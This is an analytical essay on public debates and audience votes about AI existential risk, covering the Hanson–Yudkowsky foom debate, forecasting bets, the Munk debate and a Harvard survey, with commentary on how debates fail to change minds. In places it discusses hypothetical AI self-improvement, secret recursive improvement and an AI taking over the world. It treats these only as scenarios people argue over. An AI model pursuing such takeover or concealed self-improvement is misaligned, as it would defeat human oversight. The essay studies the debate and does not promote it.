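In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and called the process "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a live debate from 2011 and some later essays in a book of more than 700 pages.

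Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But the team didn't take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

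Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that does the rewriting. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, compares the two cases to spending and reinvesting interest. A $100 bond at 10% pays $500 in interest over 50 years if the holder spends the interest each year, but the investment grows to over $11,700 if the holder reinvests it. Mathematically, y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y), because the rate of growth depends on what has already grown. Yudkowsky accepted that such a loop can also die out. Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules, soon ran out of useful changes. He expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", since very few growth rates would look gradual to a human observer.

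By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to one crux, the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the general design of minds. If a few big ones remain, a single team could find one and get far ahead, but if ability comes mostly from a vast stock of knowledge, no team can get far without everyone else. They also disagreed about which precedents to use. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, and wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence, and objected that economists assume in their models that unmodified human brains will do all the research.

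Hanson and Yudkowsky would apparently each have failed the other's Ideological Turing Test, even though they were clever, liked each other and could look up every word the other had written. After a month of posts, Hanson contrasted their two visions of the future, and Yudkowsky answered that the contrast didn't represent his views "even poorly". Yudkowsky then posted a list of his positions without arguments. In it he corrected the idea that his argument depended on an AI taking over within a week, since two years would serve it just as well. In 2013 Hanson made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's account of him.

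The live round took place in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street and lasted about 90 minutes. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Twenty fewer people took a side afterwards, which Hanson welcomed. He counted the result as a win but thought it probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such debates. Neither man changed his mind, which Yudkowsky called "really quite embarrassing" because both knew Aumann's theorem.

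Yudkowsky had explained in 2008 how mistrust can block the agreement that the theorem implies. Suppose two people each have private evidence about how a fair coin landed. Ruth says the chance of heads is 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and Tom replies that he now puts it at 25% (1 to 3). If Tom gave Ruth's evidence its full weight, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and she should adopt his 25%. But if he gave hers only half its weight, treating it as 2 to 1, his own favours tails by 6 to 1. If Ruth is sure of her evidence, she should then say 40%. They now have to argue about how far each can trust the other's judgement, and Yudkowsky thought such arguments usually end in "psychoanalysis and noise".

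Later events support Hanson on some points. Companies built today's AI with enormous amounts of human writing and computing power, which fits his emphasis on knowledge and hardware, and no company has pulled far ahead of the others. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a large database of facts that people entered by hand, and systems that learn for themselves have far outperformed it. Yudkowsky has since said that AI scaled and generalised much earlier than in the picture he presented to Hanson. Their main question, what happens once AI can do AI research without people, is still open.

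### The 2021 conversations and the Olympiad forecasts

In the autumn of 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosted a series of text chats between Yudkowsky and people who found him too pessimistic, and published the logs. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed whether an AI able to solve hard scientific problems would have to be a dangerous planner. Yudkowsky returned to the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, who ran a small alignment research group.

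Christiano expected a gradual acceleration, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before any powerful AI arrived, slightly worse versions would already be earning money. Yudkowsky expected AI to have much less effect on the economy before the decisive jump. The two spent much of the exchange looking for near-term events on which they would bet differently, and found very few.

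One exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of being able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano had revised his number after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, which he could not have done in a live debate. He restated both forecasts in a February 2022 post. He also named a partial crux, writing that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%.

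In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system solved every problem except problem 6, which was the hardest under a rule that Christiano had written down beforehand. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

The gold medal was a clear success for Yudkowsky's forecast but weak evidence for his theory. He had thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano had. If his probability was exactly 16%, someone who initially trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. But he had also allowed for the possibility that no AI would win gold. The result also fits Christiano's view rather well, because Google DeepMind's systems had won silver in 2024, within a point of gold, so winning gold the next year was fast improvement but not a jump from nothing.

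### A joint statement by the two sides

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams had also debated each other before they tried something different. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team lists three of these debates and calls its main disagreement with the other team "paradigmatic". It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this will overturn every estimate of what AI can't do.

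In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group and Sayash Kapoor spent two days at a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, searching for strong disagreements about the near future. They failed to find any, which surprised them. Carlini drafted a statement, the others rewrote it until it represented their views, and it appeared that November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Their eleven points of agreement come with several differences:

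| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI could outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
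| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether a fix will take up to ten years or much longer |
| Size of the effect | At least as large as the internet's | Whether something far larger will quickly follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
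| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control them | Whether later systems could earn that role |
| Oversight | Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with their own experts | Nothing stated |
| Use across the economy | Generally good | Nothing stated |
| Secret self-improvement | Dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement would accelerate or stall |

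The list is useful to a legislator, who can act on the audits without knowing which group is right. It is less useful for settling the dispute, because if both groups expect much the same events until 2029, those events can't show which of them understands AI better. In the adversarial collaboration's terms, questions about the next few years have a low value of discrimination (VOD). The two groups recognised this and said they were working on measures that would distinguish their predictions earlier.

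Agreement between opponents also doesn't make a prediction accurate. Both groups thought AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029, but its mathematical results in 2026 already count against this.

Other parts of the *AI 2027* forecast have had mixed results. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* group estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the speed it predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. The two camps differ most on this second figure. They have not converged on policy either. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which goes far beyond anything in the joint statement.

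### Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence

In November 2025, Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate of about 100 minutes with no audience vote. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted a ban on superintelligence until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposed a ban.

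Ball first objected that no law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. Tegmark answered that a law needn't define it, because companies would instead have to show a regulator that their product won't cause certain harms, as drug makers do. This moved the debate from a ban to a licensing system, and Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

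Ball and Shapira named different cruxes. Ball thought the crux was whether an AI system should need officials' approval in advance. He feared that officials would use that power to block anything that threatened jobs, and that licensing could help a small group dominate everyone else. Shapira thought the crux was p(doom), but Tegmark and Ball gave estimates for different events. Tegmark said that without regulation, the chance of people losing control of AI was over 90%. Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, which Shapira then repeated as 0.1%.

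Shapira concluded that if the two men's risk estimates met at 25% or 40%, they would propose similar policies. That seems too simple, because Ball could come to fear AI much more and still distrust the regulator. They came closer to agreement on a narrower point that nobody pursued. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single rule requiring companies to make a quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government. Ball had just said that he wouldn't worry about the results if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. His worry was about regulators with broader powers. A moderator could have asked Ball whether he would accept Tegmark's rule if it could never be extended to jobs.

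False claims could go uncorrected even in a long exchange. Tegmark said that the drug thalidomide had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and later repeated the number. Neither Ball nor Shapira objected. The usual estimate is around 10,000 affected babies worldwide, with very few in the United States, where a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The true story would have helped Tegmark, since it is a famous case of advance approval working.

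Neither Tegmark nor Ball announced a change of mind. Ball has also tried the Anti-Debate format, with Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* group as his opponent. Boeree, who presented the event, says its second stage also required each man to make the strongest case for the other's view and attack his own. Tegmark and Ball might have found where their views overlapped if they had done the same tasks.

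### A session that let the audience change the challenger

On 6 June, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against all challengers: that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to human extinction. Each claim got about 15 minutes. Listeners held flags, and once half had raised theirs, the next challenger took over.

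The event included under 40 minutes of argument. Nine people challenged Shapira, one of them twice, and most turns lasted between two and five minutes. The audience's flags sometimes cut off the most interesting part. When a challenger named Ishan asked what evidence there was that AI would tend towards killing people, the audience moved on just as Shapira started to answer. Shapira pointed out that listeners may sometimes have raised their flags against his replies rather than against the challenger.

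His concessions on the first claim did little to weaken his position. He granted that godlike AI might not arrive until 2032, but then said that even 2050 would be "pretty soon", a definition of "soon" that many sceptics could accept.

The third claim produced a better argument. Shapira imagined many rival groups, each with an obedient superintelligence, in something like an unstable nuclear arms race. William, a challenger, replied that Shapira also expects AI to improve itself very fast, which would give the first aligned system a month or more to stop rivals from emerging and so prevent the arms race. After the audience replaced William, Ishan returned with a similar objection, and then Marius told Shapira that he still hadn't answered it. Shapira said that his claim assumed several centres of power. Marius objected that someone who argues for doom in three steps has to justify that assumption,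 and asked whether one company would probably pull ahead. Shapira said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way." He couldn't tell whether Anthropic was even a month or two ahead of OpenAI.

This is a weakness in his case, and three challengers were needed to expose it. The flags kept anyone from pursuing the point to its end in one turn, but they also brought in people who had listened to the previous answer and noticed what was missing. Shapira did not withdraw the claim.

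### The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

Unlike any of the AI debates, the best-documented long debate on a technical question, about the origin of COVID-19, had neutral judges who gave reasons for their verdict. Rootclaim, founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates the probability of disputed explanations by combining the weight of each piece of evidence. It had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on that conclusion. Peter Miller, who had no professional background in virology, accepted the bet and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals.

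They debated on video for at least 15 hours over three sessions. Both sides had accepted the two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician. Much of the argument was about why so many of the earliest known patients had links to one seafood market in Wuhan. The debaters also disagreed about whether an unusual feature of the virus suggested engineering, and about how suspicious it was that the outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller and published their reasons. Alexander, who wrote a long account of the debate, also favoured a natural origin.

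Wilf did not accept that he had been wrong about the virus. He and his colleagues objected that live debate rewards the person who can recall more details, as Miller could, and that a written exchange would have let both sides check claims. They also thought the judges hadn't allowed enough for mistakes in their own reasoning, and so had treated the cluster at the market as far stronger evidence than it was.

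A calculation with invented numbers shows why that second objection is serious. Suppose a judge thinks such a cluster had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing if the virus came from a laboratory, but allows a 1% chance that he has misunderstood how doctors found the early cases, in which case the cluster had a 50% chance of appearing. The overall probability of the cluster after a leak rises to about 1 in 200, which makes the evidence against a leak 50 times weaker. But the same caution applies to Rootclaim's own method, which multiplies many such estimates together.

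Nothing since then has settled who was right. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a leak. The debate was still more useful to outsiders than the AI exchanges have been, because they can read why two careful judges found one side more convincing. Judges of a debate about AI risk would have a harder job, since they would have to weigh forecasts as well as evidence about the past.

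### Disagreements between Lex Fridman's guests

Researchers can also compare opponents who have never met. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two or three hours. The study was first published in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the 493 episodes released up to March 2026.

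Three language models did the work. Two of them, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, independently summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including unstated ones. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value or a definition. The third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions with the source and wrote the final one. This produced 1,943 conclusions, with about five premises each.

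The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were truly incompatible, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs and 26% in the debate about human relationships. For each incompatible pair, they looked for the premises that clashed and separated the roots from disagreements that would disappear once a root was resolved. If disagreements fell on premises at random, each type's share of the roots would match its share of the premises. For existential risk, it did not:

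| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements between them and identified three as roots. The first was whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones, and the third was whether past success at countering dangerous technologies is a guide when one failure could be final. The other four disagreements all depended on the first root, including one over whether AI safety is more like improving jet engines or building a perpetual motion machine. The first root would therefore be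 a reasonable place for a host interviewing both men to start.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. They rechecked the same summaries in June 2026 and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. These results are reassuring about the extraction, but the students compared the models' output with summaries that models had also written. They did not check whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly.

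The low figure for values deserves the most caution. Guests often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. If a model fills a gap with something uncontroversial, such as "extinction is bad", everyone will appear to agree. The researchers respond that they included these inferred premises, and that an adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by bringing opponents together. They also acknowledge that they studied people's stated reasons, which may differ from their private ones, and did not judge whether any argument was sound. LeCun and Yampolskiy might also have cleared up some disagreements, or discovered new ones, if they had talked to each other.

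### Missing cases and missing comparisons

None of the opponents in these exchanges reported giving up a main conclusion. People who agree to argue in public usually have firm views and a reputation tied to them, and people who are quietly wavering are less likely to agree, so these cases don't show that long debate fails to change minds.

Hosts and editors also choose which arguments the public can study, and some debates never take place. The Buckley Institute, a student organisation at Yale, planned an April 2026 event as a debate between Ball and Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Owens Pierre (2026), in *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned*, reports that it became a fireside chat with Bourgon instead. The event therefore left no exchange between them for the public to study.

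Even if someone clearly changed their mind after a debate, it would be hard to tell whether the debate was the cause. Between the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025 and the joint statement that November, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. They attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. If they had announced the new dates at the end of a debate, listeners might well have credited their opponents. To find out what debate adds, researchers would have to randomly assign similar pairs of opponents either to argue at length or to read the same evidence separately, and then compare how much their views changed.

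## Audience votes and surveys at public events

Listeners have less to lose by changing their minds than the speakers do, but in the best-known audience vote on AI risk, the result shifted by only about three percentage points. Hundreds of people could have changed their minds, or nobody could have, and the result would be the same.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then all four talked freely for about 40 minutes before closing statements.

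At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Asked whether the debate might change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator thought could be a record for the series. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. The number of replies is unknown.

Reports of the result differ. Von Wendt first saw a figure of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later posted a tally of 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4% gain for the sceptics, while the results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives a swing of 3%. Rounding can explain this one-point difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the drop was 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded shares of 67% and 64% are 3 points apart. The 61% figure is too low to be a rounding difference and may have been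 an incomplete count.

The sceptics won under the rules, although nearly two thirds of those who voted still sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Von Wendt, who was worried about AI and had expected them to win easily, suspected that the real shift was larger. During a show of hands, he counted the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, but those few rows were a poor sample of the audience in the concert hall.

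Von Wendt also guessed at why the sceptics did well. Bengio and Tegmark held nearly identical views, but their opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun expected machines to surpass people and thought engineers would keep them docile, whereas Mitchell considered such machines far off. LeCun may therefore have looked like the moderate. He called this explanation highly speculative, and we can't test it from the vote because nobody asked the listeners for their reasons.

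### What a three-point swing can hide

The audience vote shows only the net change in opinion, since people who move in opposite directions cancel out. More of the audience may therefore have changed their opinions than the "only 3 percent" that Munk Debates (2023) reported after the debate.

Suppose 1,000 people attend a debate, and 670 vote for the motion at the start and 330 against. Each of these invented stories ends with about 64% in favour:

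| What happened | People who changed sides | Final share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 supporters switched | 30 | 64% |
| 150 supporters and 120 opponents switched | 270 | 64% |
| A tenth of each side switched | 100 | 63.6% |
| Nobody switched, but only 384 supporters and 216 opponents voted again | 0 | 64% |
| Nobody switched, but 30 opponents had voted in favour at the start to help their side gain later | 0 | 64% |

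In the third story, the two sides are equally persuasive, since each persuades a tenth of the other's supporters to switch. The side that began with a majority loses ground because it has more supporters to lose. An even contest could therefore have produced the Munk tally. This may also be why Robin Hanson, after winning his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, remarked that contrarians usually win such votes. The opening shares also limited how much each side could gain, to 67 points for LeCun and Mitchell and 33 for Bengio and Tegmark.

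The fourth story is a serious possibility in Toronto, because people had to answer an email after they had gone home. In the example, 57% of supporters and 65% of opponents reply, and that modest difference creates the whole swing. The swing is only 30 votes, while 400 people don't reply. In Toronto, either sceptics who had enjoyed the evening or worried people may have been keener to reply. Nobody can tell which without the number of replies and some way to match them to the opening votes.

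A few determined partisans can skew the result by voting strategically. When the side that gains the most support wins, someone who wants the sceptics to win has a reason to vote for the motion in the first poll and against it in the second. There's no evidence that anyone did this in Toronto, but the published totals would look the same if 3% of the audience had.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how strongly people believe something. Tegmark argued that a risk above 10% was high enough to worry about. A listener who accepted that standard would have voted for the motion before and after the debate, even if their estimate of the risk fell from 60% to 15%.

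Organisers could fix much of this cheaply by linking each person's two votes with an anonymous code, reporting how many people moved in each direction, and asking for a probability as well as a side. These changes would not address Pinker's complaint that such audiences choose themselves. Fixing that would take a random sample, as in a deliberative poll.

### How the Munk debaters talked past each other

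*Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023) is more useful than the vote for understanding what the four speakers disagreed about. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was firmly on Bengio and Tegmark's side, but he criticised both teams and found five ways in which they had talked past each other.

LeCun disagreed with Tegmark and Bengio partly over the meaning of "threat". LeCun said there was no existential threat because he expected people to solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires that spread through a city. An onlooker can say that such fires are not much of a problem because firefighters and building codes stop them. The fire chief, whose job is to stop them, thinks about them constantly. The two may agree on every fact about fire and still vote differently on whether it threatens the city.

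The debaters also kept changing the subject. They argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes writes that if astronomers saw a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. All four debaters drifted into discussing what governments should do, which is a separate question. Byrnes himself considered the risk very large but weakly opposed a recently proposed ban on big training runs.

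Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes replies that this assumes the motion is false. He believes the chance of extinction within 50 years is above 10%, and argues that people should pay attention to a risk that large even if it takes attention from other problems. He also complains that both teams wrapped real arguments in "vibes", which he thinks is probably a good way to win a debate and a bad way to find the truth.

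The motion's wording caused some of this. "Poses" is in the present tense, so a listener who thought dangerous AI was a century away could reasonably have voted either way, and two people with identical beliefs could have cancelled each other out in the count.

Byrnes then suggested cruxes. LeCun thinks he knows, in broad outline, how to build an AI as capable as a person that will stay subservient. Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. He expects that if LeCun accepted this technical argument, several of LeCun's other points would no longer hold. For example, LeCun says good people's AI will defeat bad people's AI, but that requires someone to know how to build a powerful AI that is good.

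For Mitchell he proposed four claims that he would try to persuade her of:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
- Thirty years is still the "foreseeable future", as it is for climate policy and pensions.
- An AI could have common sense about facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, without being motivated by common sense about right and wrong.
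- Something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If telescopes showed an alien fleet approaching, nobody could calculate the odds of extinction, but it would be absurd to call them negligible.

Byrnes's suggestion about LeCun is more promising because it concerns a particular design that engineers could examine and, eventually, test. It would be a double crux if a working design would also make Byrnes much less worried. His list for Mitchell covers what he would like her to accept, but not what she could show him that would make him less worried. In both cases he was guessing at someone else's cruxes, which CFAR's method requires the other person to confirm.

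His account rules out one apparent crux. Mitchell spent part of the debate on the limits of large language models, but Byrnes agreed with her that they were a dead end, so that belief could not explain why he was worried and she wasn't.

Even an attentive viewer could misunderstand a speaker. In his summary, von Wendt first recorded 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the range was for the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt had watched closely and was on Bengio's side, so other listeners probably made the same mistake, which a vote count would not have revealed.

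### Intelligence Squared and the promise of AI

A much larger swing had occurred in March 2016 at an Intelligence Squared debate in New York. The motion was "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", according to the transcript from Open to Debate, as the organiser is now called. The writer Andrew Keen and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for it, and the sociologist James Hughes and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued against it.

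| | For the motion | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 41% | 29% |
| After | 59% | 30% | 11% |

Keen and Lanier gained 29 points and their opponents lost 11. If the same people voted both times, at least 29% of the audience changed their answer, including at least 11% who left the opposing side. In an account published on IEET, the website of the institute that Hughes directed, an audience member said the result surprised him because swings in this series are usually smaller. He had thought Hughes and Rothblatt had the better arguments, and he wondered about the wording of the motion.

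Lanier told the audience that he was not against AI algorithms and made them himself, but opposed the "fantasy life" around them. His example was the idea that a translation program is a free-standing creature, when it depends on the work of millions of human translators. Keen said in his closing statement that the debate was about the ideology of the other team and not about AI itself. A listener could therefore have voted for the motion because she thought AI was dangerous or because she thought it was overhyped, although people who hold those two views are on opposite sides of the debate about existential risk.

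The voting instructions were also ambiguous. Before the first vote, the moderator warned people to be careful because the motion contained a negative. Before the second, he said it was time to learn which side they felt had "argued the best", then asked them to vote on the motion again. Someone who found Lanier more impressive but still trusted AI had to decide which of the two questions to answer. The moderator sensibly waited until after the first vote to explain how the series picks its winner, which makes strategic voting harder for newcomers. But he recognised many regulars in the hall, who would already have known the rule.

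Online voters reached the opposite verdict. Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* reports 57 online votes for the motion and 87 against, or 40% to 60%. The article gives no opening figures for this group, so they may have moved towards Keen and Lanier too, from a much lower starting point. They may also have been fonder of technology than the people who bought tickets.

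### What the winning sides did

A witty speaker or a badly worded motion can decide a single debate. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 US Intelligence Squared debates from 2006 to 2015 to find out whether winners mostly repeat their own points or take up their opponents'.

The researchers identified the 20 words that most distinguished each side's opening statements from the other's. In a debate about whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one side's words included "debt" and "college" and the other's included "volunteer". The researchers then measured how much each side used its own and its opponents' words in the open discussion. They also tracked words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other then used at least twice.

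Winning teams took up more of the new words their opponents had introduced than losing teams did. Three people read a sample of 50 cases to see how teams used these words. The team challenged its opponents' point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. For instance, when one speaker called millennials "digital natives", the other side replied that an older generation had founded the companies that made them so. The side that gave this reply won, gaining 20 points to its opponents' 5. The method was wrong in 13 of the 50 cases, often because the two teams were using the same word for different ideas.

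A statistical model based on these patterns picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for a model that used only the audience's laughter and applause. Teams that dealt with their opponents' points tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for people who worry that stage debates reward evasion. This doesn't show that engaging with an opponent wins votes, because a team with a stronger case may win for that reason and also find it easier to answer objections. The researchers also defined the winner by vote swing, and in 30% of the debates the two sides' gains were less than ten points apart.

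*Winning on the Merits* (2017) studied 118 debates from the same series, using a model to estimate how strong each topic was for each side. Winning sides used strong topics more often, and they tended to move the discussion towards topics that favoured them and hurt their opponents. A team can do this while also answering its opponents, so the two studies are compatible. But the 2017 study suggests that the changes of subject Byrnes complained about may help a team win. When Mitchell turned from extinction to bias and misinformation, she moved to problems that her opponents could hardly deny, though it is unknown whether that won her any votes in Toronto.

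### The Harvard event of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

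Kestin and Soares asked everyone for their p(doom) if companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Before the event 129 people answered, and afterwards 113 did. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, so unlike the Munk organisers they could count how many moved in each direction. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not change.

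The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The event looks about three times as persuasive when measured by the median, partly because the survey recorded answers in ranges, each counted here as its midpoint. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order of size, so it jumps by 20 points when that answer moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean is the better summary here. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more also rose modestly, from 57% to 65%.

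People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The four groups began with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did. Their estimates most likely failed to rise because they had already heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded to Kestin's question about whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

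Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had known only a little. The share who felt "very" or "completely" confident went from 17% to 28%. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally have come from hearing one able advocate. A newcomer who learns in an hour that serious researchers' estimates run from nearly zero to over 90% has good reason to become less sure of her own estimate. The survey did not test whether people could explain Soares's argument or a sceptic's reply to it, so it is unclear whether their understanding improved along with their confidence.

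Kestin put objections to Soares that he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. But he was there to draw out Soares's case as well as to test it, and he had no rival position to defend, so nobody on stage was trying to show that Soares's answers failed. In Toronto, both sides had advocates and opinion barely moved. This contrast is what one would expect if opposing arguments partly cancel out, but it is only suggestive, because the two audiences answered different questions nearly three years apart.

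The study had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing Soares. The short gap between the surveys rules out some other explanations, such as news about AI, since very little could reach people during the talk. But people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they could tell what answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of thinking about extinction by randomly assigning half the audience to an equally long discussion with a sceptic as the guest. If estimates had risen there too, Soares's arguments could not have been the main cause.

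Missing answers are a smaller problem here than in Toronto. Forty people took only the first survey, and among them, those who moved down would have had to outnumber those who moved up by 23 to cancel the net upward movement. That is possible if unpersuaded people left early, but the group would have had to be very lopsided.

### Televised debates before elections

Kestin and Soares also didn't contact people again, so they can't say how long the change lasted. Research on elections gives some reason for doubt. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries that asked people before an election how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted. They could examine the effect of 56 television debates in 31 of these elections, across seven countries.

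The economists Le Pennec and Pons reasoned that if a debate helps voters decide, people interviewed just after it should be more likely to vote the way they said they would than people interviewed just before. This measure avoids the main weakness of a vote swing. If a debate sent a hundred undecided people to each side, the gap between the candidates would not change, but all two hundred would now give a lasting answer. The economists also had to account for people settling on a candidate as an election approaches, even without a debate. In a simple comparison of polls before and after one debate, that trend can look like the debate's effect. Because the debates took place 5 to 44 days before the vote, they could separate the trend from the effect of the debates.

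Le Pennec and Pons found that debates had no effect over the next three days. Over the last 60 days of a campaign, the share of people whose intention matched their eventual vote rose by 17 percentage points. The best estimate of a typical debate's contribution to that rise was slightly below zero, and it was at most half a point. Even people who said they had watched the debates showed no effect. An earlier laboratory experiment on a 2004 US presidential debate found that viewers' opinions of the candidates changed a lot immediately afterwards. Le Pennec and Pons take the difference as a sign that the effects of debates fade quickly. The Harvard survey, like the votes in Toronto and New York, measured opinion when any effect was likely to be largest.

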